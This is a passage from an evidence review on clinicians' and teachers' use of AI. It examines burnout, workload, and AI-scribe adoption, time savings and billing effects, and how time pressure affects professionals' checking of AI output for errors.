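Other studies of health workers disagree about whether AI use goes with more burnout or less. Guo and colleagues cite a survey of 6,726 Chinese radiologists in which AI users had 20% higher odds of burnout, but they also cite a study in which radiologists who spent more time using AI had less burnout. In *The double-edged sword of generative AI in dermatology*, dermatologists who used generative AI more often tended to be less emotionally exhausted. The correlation was −0.69, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, but the plausible range was wide, from −0.87 to −0.37. Exhaustion may also make people less willing to adopt new technology. In *How Digital Stress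 and eHealth Literacy Relate to Missed Nursing Care*, a study of 239 hospital nurses, those under more stress from technology were more exhausted and less willing to accept AI decision support. The study measured the nurses' attitudes toward AI, not their use of it.

AI may also add to the workload of the people who use it. Among doctors in Guo's survey who worked three or more nights a week, AI users had about 14 times the odds of burnout of non-users. This estimate is weak evidence because it comes from only 112 doctors and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 81. In separate interviews with ten doctors, one said that constantly checking AI output against clinical reality might take more mental effort than the AI saved. Another said of the time saved, "We aren't working less, we are just expected to produce more".

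### Teachers, social workers and programmers

Research on teachers provides the strongest support for the workload claim. *Artificial Intelligence and the Teaching Workforce* (2026) analyses American teachers' answers to TALIS 2024, an international survey. Teachers who used AI for a wider range of tasks had more stress and poorer well-being, after adjustment for other factors. Long working hours were strongly linked to strain. But the survey took place at one point in time, and the paper raises the concern that using AI for more tasks could itself cause stress.

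In a smaller, nationally representative survey of more than 400 American teachers, which the researchers describe in Education Week (2026), AI did not directly reduce perceived workload. Teachers who were more confident with AI tended to feel more capable in the important parts of their job, and any benefit seemed to come through that feeling.

Most other surveys of teachers measure what AI did for them after they adopted it. Gallup, working with the Walton Family Foundation, surveyed 2,232 American teachers in spring 2025 and estimated that regular users saved 5.9 hours a week. In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,033 teachers similar questions for BETT, which runs a trade show for educational technology. Kenney reports that half said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours, and one in ten said it had added work. Perhaps some teachers spent the time they saved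 on other parts of the job. Neither survey result shows whether the busiest teachers were the first to use AI.

Workload can also be hard to separate from a lack of support. In interviews for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), four of six government-school teachers raised workload pressure and none mentioned institutional support for AI. Of five private-school teachers, one raised workload and four mentioned support. Interviews with 11 people are only suggestive, but if a survey measured workload alone, researchers could mistake the effect of poor support for the effect of overwork.

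Only rough figures exist for social work. Blease and colleagues cite a November 2023 survey of 938 British public-sector professionals, including social workers and NHS staff, in which 22% used generative AI and 45% knew of colleagues who did. Those figures don't show whether use is related to workload.

In software development, employers may sometimes create the link between workload and AI use. Programmers quoted in *From Gains to Strains* (2025) said AI increased their workload because they had to clean up its mistakes, and one complained of having to use it just to produce a figure for management. A demanding employer might therefore raise both, even if neither affected the other.

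### Other explanations

Curiosity plays some part. A few of the Swedish doctors programmed their own tools to see what AI could do, which at first takes more time than it saves. About a quarter of the clinicians in Wolters Kluwer's survey said they used unapproved tools out of curiosity or to experiment. Curiosity may better explain why people try a tool than why they keep using it, but none of these surveys followed the same people over time.

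Better tools outside work are at least as plausible an explanation. In the global study that *Detecting Shadow AI* cites, 70% used free public AI tools and only 42% used ones from their employer. Of the 36 AI users in Atlanta, 28 mainly used OpenEvidence, the free medical question-answering tool, and only four mainly used the better-known ChatGPT. They seem to have chosen a tool for its medical content, or because colleagues recommended it. Wolters Kluwer's survey combined "better functionality" and "lack of approved tools" in one answer, though the two call for different remedies. A hospital with no approved tool can buy one, but another purchase may not change much if staff already find the approved tool worse than the free one.

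The evidence on age is mixed. *Generative AI in medicine* reports that younger GPs in Britain were more likely to use generative AI, and that German orthopaedic and trauma specialists aged 45 or under used ChatGPT more often than older colleagues. In Atlanta, 16 of 20 clinicians aged 35 or under used AI, compared with 20 of 34 older ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But in Wolters Kluwer's survey, 16% of clinicians with less than five years in practice said they never used AI tools, compared with 3% of those with five to 19 years and 5% of those with 20 or more.

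The largest survey of nurses covered here also found no clear effect of age or experience. For *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, Carter (2026) surveyed 1,136 American nurses in June and July 2026. They came from a commercial online panel, which may overrepresent people who are comfortable with technology. In the previous 12 months, 65.3% had used a tool such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for work. Carter did not measure workload or ask whether the tool was approved.

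Carter found that nurses who didn't know whether their workplace had an AI policy had 38% lower odds of using AI than nurses who said there was no policy. Having a policy made no clear difference. These results count against the idea that staff use AI because nobody has told them the rules. But people who use AI may be more likely to find out about the rules, which would produce the same pattern, so better communication might still change what staff do.

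Bans don't seem to stop everyone either. Only 35 of the British GPs said their employer had prohibited generative AI, but they were more likely to use it than GPs whose employers had not. Perhaps some practices introduced a ban after discovering that doctors were already using the tools.

Encouragement from management is more consistently linked to AI use. For each extra point of support from their supervisor on a five-point scale, nurses had 42% higher odds of using AI. Managers and administrators had about 80% higher odds than bedside nurses. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 30,000 American employees, with adoption highest among senior leaders. In the international TALIS data, teachers who had received AI training were much more likely to use AI in their teaching, according to Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence*.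 But these studies include approved tools, and a supportive boss better explains the use of those tools than secret use. Black Book found that front-line staff at organisations with mature AI governance were 30% less likely to use unapproved AI every week. They may have had better approved tools, or more reason not to report their use.

People's answers about their own use can also be unreliable. In Carter's survey, 129 nurses who said they had not used AI for work in the past year also reported using it for clinical tasks at least some of the time. Carter attributes this to the different time frames of the two questions. Computer logs, such as those of scribe use or of Ontario civil servants' visits to unapproved AI sites, avoid this problem but can't record what staff do on their own phones.

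## What usage records and trials of AI scribes show

When an employer supplies an AI scribe, the software logs every recording and draft, and the EHR logs how long the doctor then spends on the note. Researchers can use these logs to see who starts using a scribe, how soon, and how much time it saves, without relying on anyone's memory. They can also test whether clinicians with more documentation take up an approved scribe sooner, and whether it then lightens their work. But because employers supplied all the scribes in these studies, the logs can't show whether overloaded clinicians are more willing to skip the approval process.

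### A staggered rollout to 1,868 doctors

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, followed an academic health network with six hospitals from May 2024 to November 2025, as it gave its doctors access to a scribe made by Abridge. Doctors got access at different times and did not know the exact date in advance, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison. For example, if one doctor got access in July and another in December, the researchers could compare how the first doctor's work changed between July and November with how the second's changed over the same months. They counted everyone with access as exposed, including doctors who ignored the scribe, so that keen users would not distort the result.

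Before doctors got the scribe, billed output followed the same trend among those who got it earlier and those who got it later, which supports the comparison. But Aslim and colleagues don't explain how the network chose who went first. If it started with clinics that were about to take on more patients, the comparison would wrongly attribute that growth to the scribe.

Within a month of getting access to the scribe, 56% of doctors had created their first AI note, and nearly all had done so within fourteen months. Average use rose from about 20 AI notes in the first month to nearly 80 per month after a year.

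The later figures describe only the doctors who got access early. The study covers 1,868 doctors over 19 months, or 35,492 doctor-months, but only about 10,000 of those came after a doctor got access. The average doctor therefore had the scribe for just over five months of the study, and only those who got it by September 2024 could be followed for fourteen months. The study also counted a doctor as an adopter after a single note. Doctors with access used the scribe at least once in 71% of months and averaged 29 AI notes a month.

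Counting adopters can exaggerate how much people use a tool. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a separate study of the AI scribe Abridge among 332 doctors. Over eight weeks, the share of doctors who had adopted it rose from 15% to 50%, but the share of all notes written with it rose only from 5% to 15%.

### How much of the AI's text doctors kept

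Aslim and colleagues report that doctors accepted 80% to 90% of the AI's text unchanged. That figure covers only the notes that doctors kept and sent to the EHR, which seem to have been a minority. The paper's text gives 29% as the share of sessions in which doctors kept the AI note, but its table defines the same 29% as a yes-or-no measure for each doctor in each month. If 29% is the share of sessions, and kept and discarded notes were about equally long, only about a quarter of the text the scribe drafted reached the record unchanged.

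The other drafts weren't necessarily bad. Doctors may have been trying out the software, or they may have copied sections into the chart by hand. Abridge allows this, but it may not count as keeping the note. The figure was higher for primary care doctors (41%) than for other specialists (24%), perhaps because the drafts suit routine office visits better.

A high acceptance rate also doesn't show whether scribes are being used safely, because a doctor who reads an accurate draft carefully before signing it leaves the same log as one who signs it without reading. Aslim and colleagues see the rate as a sign of trust, and suggest that experienced doctors learn to structure their visits so that the scribe produces better notes. They estimate that acceptance was 4 percentage points higher in months two to five than in the first month, and nearly 11 points higher in months six to twelve. If the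 drafts did not improve by as much, the increase would be a worrying sign that doctors were checking them less carefully.

But the size of the increase is uncertain. The estimate uses 27,639 doctor-months, though doctors had access in only about 10,000, so it must include months when acceptance was zero because the doctor had no scribe. A month-by-month graph shows the rate staying at roughly 80% to 85% throughout.

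Abridge supplied the usage data for the study by Aslim and colleagues. They thank the company for "administrative support", open the paper with a quotation from its chief executive, and take their account of the scribe's accuracy from the company's own tests. They don't say that Abridge paid for the research or influenced the results, but its involvement is a good reason to compare their findings with studies in which the vendor had no part.

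### Two randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which began in November 2024. The trial randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use another scribe called Nabla, or work as usual. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note than those working as usual, with a plausible range of 1.8% to 17.2%. Doctors with DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

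Low use probably diluted the effect. Doctors used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%, and about 15% of the doctors with a scribe never used it. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where doctors used it, it cut note time in those visits by about a third. But doctors chose when to use it and may have picked the visits that suited it best, so using it in every visit might not save as much time per visit.

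Doctors in both scribe groups reported feeling better, including the group that saved no measurable time. On a survey of burnout and working conditions scored from 10 to 50, doctors with DAX improved by 2.8 points more than the comparison group, and doctors with Nabla by 2.7. Exhaustion fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla on a scale of 0 to 4, though the Nabla result just missed statistical significance. Everyone knew who had a scribe, so hope among doctors who had one and disappointment among those who didn't could explain some of the difference.

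The University of Wisconsin ran a smaller trial with heavier use, reported in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026). All 66 participants eventually got Abridge, in three waves assigned at random, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. The participants, 48 of them doctors and the rest nurse practitioners or physician assistants, had volunteered, and they used the scribe for about 71% of their notes. The hospital bought its licences in the ordinary way, and Abridge gave the trial no money.

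Participants spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. Work outside clinic hours also seemed to fall, but scaling the data to an eight-hour day created some extreme values. After Afshar and Baumann removed the top 3% of values, that reduction was 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant. The reduction in note time remained after a similar check.

The share of participants with high exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* gives the average reduction as 0.44 points, with a plausible range of 0.25 to 0.62. After the trial, nearly all of the ten participants interviewed said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if the health system took the scribe away. Staff may therefore object strongly if a clinic wants to cancel its licence.

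Vendors can change a scribe without telling their customers. Afshar and Baumann point out that a scribe may work differently in week 15 of a trial than it did in week two, so they checked their data for sudden shifts over rolling two-week periods.

### Five health systems over two years

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, was not randomized. It compared 1,809 clinicians who got a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic institutions between June 2023 and August 2025. Clinicians with a scribe spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight hours of appointments, a 10% reduction. The study also found the 13-minute saving in total EHR time, or about 3%. The smaller overall saving suggests that clinicians used a little of the time they saved on notes for other work in the record, such as answering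 messages or reading test results.

Adopters who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation, but only 32% of adopters used it that much. EHR work outside scheduled hours fell by only three minutes, which could be due to chance. Some alternative analyses found a significant reduction, so a small effect remains possible.

Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that such small time savings were unlikely to fully explain the drops in burnout in other studies. One of them, a survey of Mass General Brigham clinicians, reported a drop of 22 percentage points, according to Reynolds. The UCLA trial is consistent with Mishuris's view, since doctors with DAX felt less exhausted without clearly saving time.

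### Why felt and logged savings differ

*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues, 2026) compared what doctors reported about AI scribes with what their logs recorded. It studied 310 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), 252 of whom answered a survey about 90 days after they started using a scribe. Of these, 86.5% said the scribe reduced their documentation time. Average logged time did fall, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, but individual doctors' answers were not reliably linked to changes in their own logged time. Doctors whose logged time had not changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe had "significantly" reduced it, compared with only 43% for doctors who saved 20 minutes an hour.

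One explanation is that a scribe saves effort as well as time. A doctor who no longer has to remember a conversation until the evening may find the work easier even if reading and correcting the draft takes as long as writing the note did. In the Wisconsin interviews, participants described work outside clinic hours as "rare" after they got the scribe, though the logs showed no clear reduction.

The survey and the logs also measured different things. Doctors reported how the scribe affected their documentation time, while the logs recorded that time before and after they started using it. If a doctor's cases became more complicated that winter, the scribe could have saved time even though the total didn't fall, and the doctor would have been right to report a saving. Normal week-to-week variation also makes a saving of a few minutes hard to notice.

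Some of the logged saving may not be due to the scribe either. Adler-Milstein and colleagues found that documentation time fell by nearly five minutes an hour, but they had no comparison group. They also estimated that each additional 10% of visits in which a doctor used the scribe was associated with half a minute less documentation per hour, or about three minutes at the average level of use, 59% of visits. Adler-Milstein owns stock in a scribe company, but a finding that doctors misjudge how much time they save does not help the industry.

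Some gaps between reported and logged time savings are smaller than they first appear. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors reported saving hours a week on EHR work outside clinic time, while logs showed 13.6 minutes less note-writing a day, or more than an hour over a five-day week. The logs covered only heavy users and the survey covered everyone, so the two figures don't describe the same people. Burnout did not change significantly in that study, unlike in the randomised trials.

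A hospital that surveys its doctors will therefore learn whether they like the scribe, which matters if it wants to retain its doctors, but not how much time they save or whether they spend enough of the time saved checking the notes.

### Do clinicians with more documentation start sooner?

If workload speeds the uptake of AI, clinicians with the most documentation should be the first to use a scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues' data allow a rough test, because clinicians at four of the five institutions chose whether to opt in. Before adoption, adopters spent 2.68 hours on documentation per eight hours of appointments, compared with 2.55 for non-adopters, a difference of about eight minutes. Both groups averaged 3.53 hours of EHR work outside scheduled hours, which is one of the most direct measures of workload pressure.

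In primary care, adopters had been busier than non-adopters, with 36.3 visits a week compared with 30.7. But the institutions had different rules about who could have a scribe, and some depended on how many patients a clinician saw, so managers may have selected the busy doctors. Also, nearly three-quarters of the non-adopters worked at one institution, Mass General Brigham, so any comparison of the two groups partly compares hospitals.

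*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reports a similar result from an older study of 3,442 doctors. Those who used a scribe had spent 5.3 minutes on each note before they had one, compared with 5.0 minutes for non-users. That difference is too small to explain much about which doctors start using one.

In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, primary care doctors created their first AI note no sooner than other specialists did, even though the researchers regard primary care as particularly burdened by documentation. But primary care doctors eventually reached 80 to 100 AI notes a month, while other specialists reached only 20 to 25. Some of that difference must come from the number of office visits, since a surgeon in an operating theatre has fewer conversations to record.

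Clinicians who spend more time on documentation appear to save more time with AI scribes. Adler-Milstein and colleagues found that the same increase in scribe use was associated with a larger time saving among doctors who had previously been slow at documentation. Rotenstein and colleagues found that primary care clinicians saved 27 minutes of documentation per eight hours of appointments, compared with 12 or 13 minutes for medical specialists and seven for surgical specialists. The clinicians who used the scribe most had also started with more documentation time than lighter users, 2.85 hours compared with 2.61.

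Workload therefore seems to affect how much clinicians use a scribe, and how much they gain from it, more than how soon they try it. This supports the argument's third step less than the speed of adoption might suggest. When an employer offers a free, approved tool with training, nearly everyone may try it, so any effect of workload on adoption would be hard to detect. Workload could matter more for unapproved tools, which take more initiative to find and carry some risk, but these logs don't cover them.

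### Relief or more visits?

A doctor who saves time can finish earlier or see more patients. None of the five institutions in Rotenstein and colleagues' study required clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe. Even so, adopters delivered 0.49 more visits a week (1.7%) than they would have if they had followed the same trend as non-adopters. Visits fell in both groups over the study but fell less among adopters, so many adopters would not have noticed any extra work.

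For every eight scheduled hours, the 3% reduction in EHR time saved 13 minutes, while the 1.7% increase in visits would add about eight minutes of appointments if the extra visits lasted as long as the others. The same calculation gives very different results for different groups.

| Clinicians with a scribe | EHR minutes saved per 8 clinic hours | Extra visits a week | Extra appointment minutes per 8 clinic hours |
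|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 13 | 0.49 | 8 |
| Primary care | 25 | 0.18 | 2 |
| Medical specialties | 10 | 0.67 | 13 |
| Surgical specialties | 3 | 0.37 | 7 |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | 21 | 1.02 | 16 |

Primary care clinicians seem to have kept most of the time they saved, while medical specialists may have spent all of theirs on extra visits. The last column leaves out the EHR work that the extra visits create. On the other hand, clinicians may have fitted some of these visits into gaps in their paid workday. Each estimate has a wide margin of error, and for surgeons neither the time saved nor the number of extra visits is clearly different from zero.

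Pay may influence whether doctors use the time saved to see more patients. In Aslim and colleagues' network, doctors' visits increased by five or six a month. Doctors' contracts there typically combine a salary with a bonus for billed work, so a doctor who fills the saved time with visits earns more. But one clinician in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* said that AI "didn't make it any easier to see more patients".

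Doctors who use the time an AI scribe saves to see more patients have more draft notes to review and can't spend that time reviewing them. This matters for the checking of AI notes as well as for burnout.

### Higher bills: care or coding?

American health systems measure doctors' billed work in relative value units. In Aslim and colleagues' examples, a short, simple office visit is worth 1.30 units and a long, complex one 2.80. Access to the scribe raised the average doctor's total by about 35 units a month, or 21% of the earlier average. Visits billed at the two highest levels of complexity rose by about three a month.

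The changes in office visits explain only part of this increase. Six extra visits a month, half at 2.80 units and half at 1.30, would add about 12 units, a third of the total. The rest could come from procedures, smaller shifts in billing level, or error in the estimates.

Other research finds much smaller gains. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) examined billing by 1,565 UCSF doctors. UCSF reports that those who adopted a scribe billed 1.81 more units a week (5.8%) and had 2.8% more visits. Aslim and colleagues' estimate works out to about eight units a week, more than four times as much. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, adopters brought in an estimated $167 more a month from office visits.

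Extra visits account for about half of the UCSF increase, so the average visit must also have earned more. It is hard to tell whether this reflects better records or inflated ones, a problem researchers also had after EHRs spread. Aslim and colleagues write that the shift "need not indicate upcoding". A scribe records a visit more completely, they argue, so doctors can now bill for complexity that they used to leave out, and doctors with more time may also accept more complicated patients. Under either explanation, they write, the gains reflect work that doctors actually did and not just a change in coding. But Aslim and colleagues did not check notes or bills against what happened in the visits.

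Even if they are right, some of the 21% is not a gain in productivity. When a doctor starts charging the correct price for a visit that used to be underbilled, the patient gets the same care as before. Holmgren and colleagues leave open whether their own result comes from additional services or from changes in coding.

The Wisconsin trial provides some evidence for the more favourable view. Professional coders helped to score 6,110 notes, half of them written with the scribe, on how well the billed diagnoses matched the note. The AI notes scored 6.87 out of 10 and the human notes 5.94. But the comparison did not cover the level of visit billed, and it checked the bill only against the note. If a scribe's note made a visit sound more complicated than it was, the bill would still match the note. The unchanged rate of denied claims at UCSF has the same weakness, because insurers also rely largely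 on the documentation.

The evidence on the other side comes mainly from insurers. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports that analysts for Blue Cross Blue Shield, an association of health insurers, linked about $2.3 billion in extra spending to more aggressive, AI-enabled coding. ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* reports that at the hospitals where diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth rose fastest, patients did not get the additional care that the diagnosis should have led to. Comparing diagnoses with treatment is a better test than comparing bills with notes. But the analysts inferred AI's role from billing patterns, and hospitals also use AI coding tools unrelated to scribes. Insurers also have an obvious interest in the conclusion.

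Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of established patients' visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. The company considers fraud unlikely and suggests that doctors used to underbill. The data can't show what caused the increase, because there was no comparison group, most of the period came before scribes were common, and the billing rules changed in 2021. The company also cites its earlier finding that the second-highest code became more common in doctors' offices generally.

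Hospitals and insurers are already acting on their own interpretations. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses some insurers of automatically cutting payments for higher-level visits without reading the notes, forcing hospitals into expensive appeals. Vendors increasingly advertise scribes as a source of revenue. *Policy brief*, an article on the "coding arms race", quotes the scribe company Ambience saying in July 2025 that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". Hospitals that buy scribes to raise revenue would want them even if their doctors were not overloaded, so rapid purchasing is poor evidence that workload drives adoption.

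Axios reports that insurers and health care providers in one working group agreed that billed complexity had risen, especially in 2025, but that there were no good data for that year to confirm it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calls the overall effect of AI documentation and coding tools on health spending uncertain. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health plan to use Medicare claims to separate the effect of seeing more patients from the effect of coding visits more intensively.

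Claims alone can't show whether a particular visit deserved its billing code. Independent coders could check by listening to a recording of the visit without seeing the AI's note, assigning a billing level and comparing it with the one the doctor charged. Trilliant Health argues that scribes make such audits possible because they create a record of every visit. But the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps its recordings and transcripts for only 30 days, so an audit would have to start soon after the visit.

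## Experiments on checking AI output under time pressure

The safety of a scribe's notes depends heavily on the clinician's final review. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician the "final filter" and warns that people rely too much on automation when they are short of time or have too much work. It also points out that hospitals often buy AI to reduce mental effort, but clinicians may have to check less carefully to get that benefit.

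Experiments show clearly that professionals often accept wrong advice from AI. Few experiments have varied how much time people had to check the advice, and their results are mixed.

### How researchers measure missed errors

To measure automation bias, researchers need cases in which they know the AI is wrong. They can plant errors or use a real system whose mistakes they have identified. They also need to know how people would have done without the wrong advice, because a doctor who agrees with a bad suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. Some researchers use a comparison group. Others ask the same people to judge the same cases twice, first alone and later with AI, and count the correct answers that people change to match wrong advice. To test time pressure, researchers add a countdown for some people or some cases.

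*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

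Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7.

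The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors did no harm in the other three, the doctors lost about 28 points on the cases where the advice was wrong. Because every doctor had the training and the same 75 minutes, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse or whether more time would have helped.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task with AI at least two weeks later. For half the images in each round, they worked against a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real program that was very accurate on about half the images and made large errors on many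 of the others.

Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or 7%, an expert who had been right without AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. In another 29, the expert corrected an earlier mistake with the AI's help.

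The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including many in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The chance that wrong advice overturns a correct judgement must therefore be higher. If, for example, 140 of the estimates combined a correct first answer with wrong advice, the experts would have abandoned their correct answer in 27% of those.

These reversals were equally common with and without a countdown, occurring in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. With so few cases, the true rates could plausibly differ by about four percentage points in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a 50% increase.

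When experts gave way to wrong advice, their errors were larger under the countdown, but chance could easily explain the difference. Their estimates were 27.8 percentage points from the truth on average with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Each average comes from only 19 estimates, and these varied widely.

The evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI is firmer. Their average reliance across all the images, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown, a statistically significant increase. Relying more on AI isn't always a mistake. Although the AI sometimes misled the experts, it reduced their average error under the countdown from 15.3 points to 12.2.

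Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same estimates in more detail. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew when a countdown was running. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Because the data come from the same 28 people, these results don't independently confirm the earlier analysis. Rosbach and colleagues also note that some earlier studies of automation found more reliance under time pressure, while others found less.

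### Whether people see the advice first

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters when people see an AI's recommendation. They asked members of the public to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation with the question, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

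In the second of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 316 people to work for 20 minutes with or without on-screen timers. The timers suggested 60 seconds per alien but did not cut anyone off.

| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | | |
| No AI | 66% | 51% |
| AI advice first | 77% | 74% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% |
| **Seconds per question** | | |
| No AI | 86 | 44 |
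| AI advice first | 76 | 41 |
| Own answer first | 79 | 55 |
| **Wrong or second-best advice accepted** | | |
| AI advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure clearly made people who saw the AI's advice first more likely to accept poor advice. People who had to answer before seeing the advice were better at resisting poor advice but took 14 seconds longer per question. The two groups had about the same overall accuracy, because people who accepted the advice quickly also benefited when it was right. Time pressure hurt people without AI the most. A fair test of AI in a busy clinic therefore has to compare it with what busy doctors do unaided, not with careful work by doctors with plenty of time.

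The first experiment, in which 159 people alternated between shifts with and without timers, found no significant increase in over-reliance, possibly because people who had worked with timers kept working quickly after the timers were gone. If clinicians behave similarly, an occasional quiet afternoon may not be enough to restore careful checking.

AI scribes use the riskier order, since the doctor sees a finished draft before writing anything. Making doctors write a full note first would remove the benefit of a scribe. As a compromise, doctors could enter the diagnosis, any drug changes and any allergies before opening the draft.

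### How many errors doctors catch in drafts

In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, a task closer to everyday work than choosing a medicine for an alien. According to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and did about equally badly with factual errors and omissions.

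Real AI drafts contain many problems that doctors need to catch. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. The AI's draft replies were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

Human review can also work much better than it did in Biro's experiment. *For the record*, a review of voice technology, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But older speech recognition only transcribes what the doctor dictates, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. An AI scribe writes its own fluent sentences, so its errors may be harder to notice.

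### A worked example of missed errors

The number of faulty notes that reach the record each day is the number of notes, times the share of drafts with an error, times the share of those errors the doctor misses.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured the error rate of three commercial scribes on the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations. An AI model proposed possible errors in the 565 resulting notes, and then the same model and one from a different developer each tried to refute them. At least one error survived in 31.3% of notes, or 24.8% after the researchers set aside invented names and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible in the recording, and the scribe noted an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin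 during a heart attack.

One clinician upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors and another upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But the share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97% in a sample of the notes, depending on the reviewers' standard.

If a doctor signs 20 notes a day and a quarter of the drafts contain one important error, the doctor receives five faulty drafts a day.

| Share of errors the doctor catches | Faulty notes reaching the record each day | Each year |
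|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 110 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 220 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 440 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 770 |

A small lapse in checking causes the largest proportional increase in missed errors when the doctor is usually careful. If the doctor's catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, twice as many errors reach the record. That drop would cancel the benefit of a new scribe that made half as many errors. This could easily happen, because people tend to check less when a system seems reliable.

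Doctors have little spare time to check notes more closely. In the five-institution study by Rotenstein and colleagues, clinicians with an AI scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of appointments. If they wrote 20 notes in that time, they saved 48 seconds per note, so an extra minute spent checking each one would take more time than the scribe saved.

The table shows errors, not injured patients. It also doesn't show how many errors the scribe adds, since doctors make mistakes in their own notes too. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes from two public research collections with the transcripts of the visits, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note. So a scribe could leave hundreds of errors a year in the record and still be an improvement on doctors' own notes.

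### Attempts to improve checking

One approach is to hide AI advice that is likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made diagnoses with and without AI. On cases where the AI was inaccurate, they were right 63% of the time without its predictions and 53% with them. When the software withheld some of its predictions, their accuracy recovered to 62%. But withholding predictions led clinicians to miss more diagnoses, perhaps because some found a missing prediction reassuring.

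Another approach is to have the AI explain its answers. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists were most accurate when a language model gave its reasoning step by step. But the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Both can be true because an explanation that makes advice more persuasive will raise average accuracy if the advice is usually right. Long explanations also take time to read, so they may help doctors least when they are under the most time pressure.

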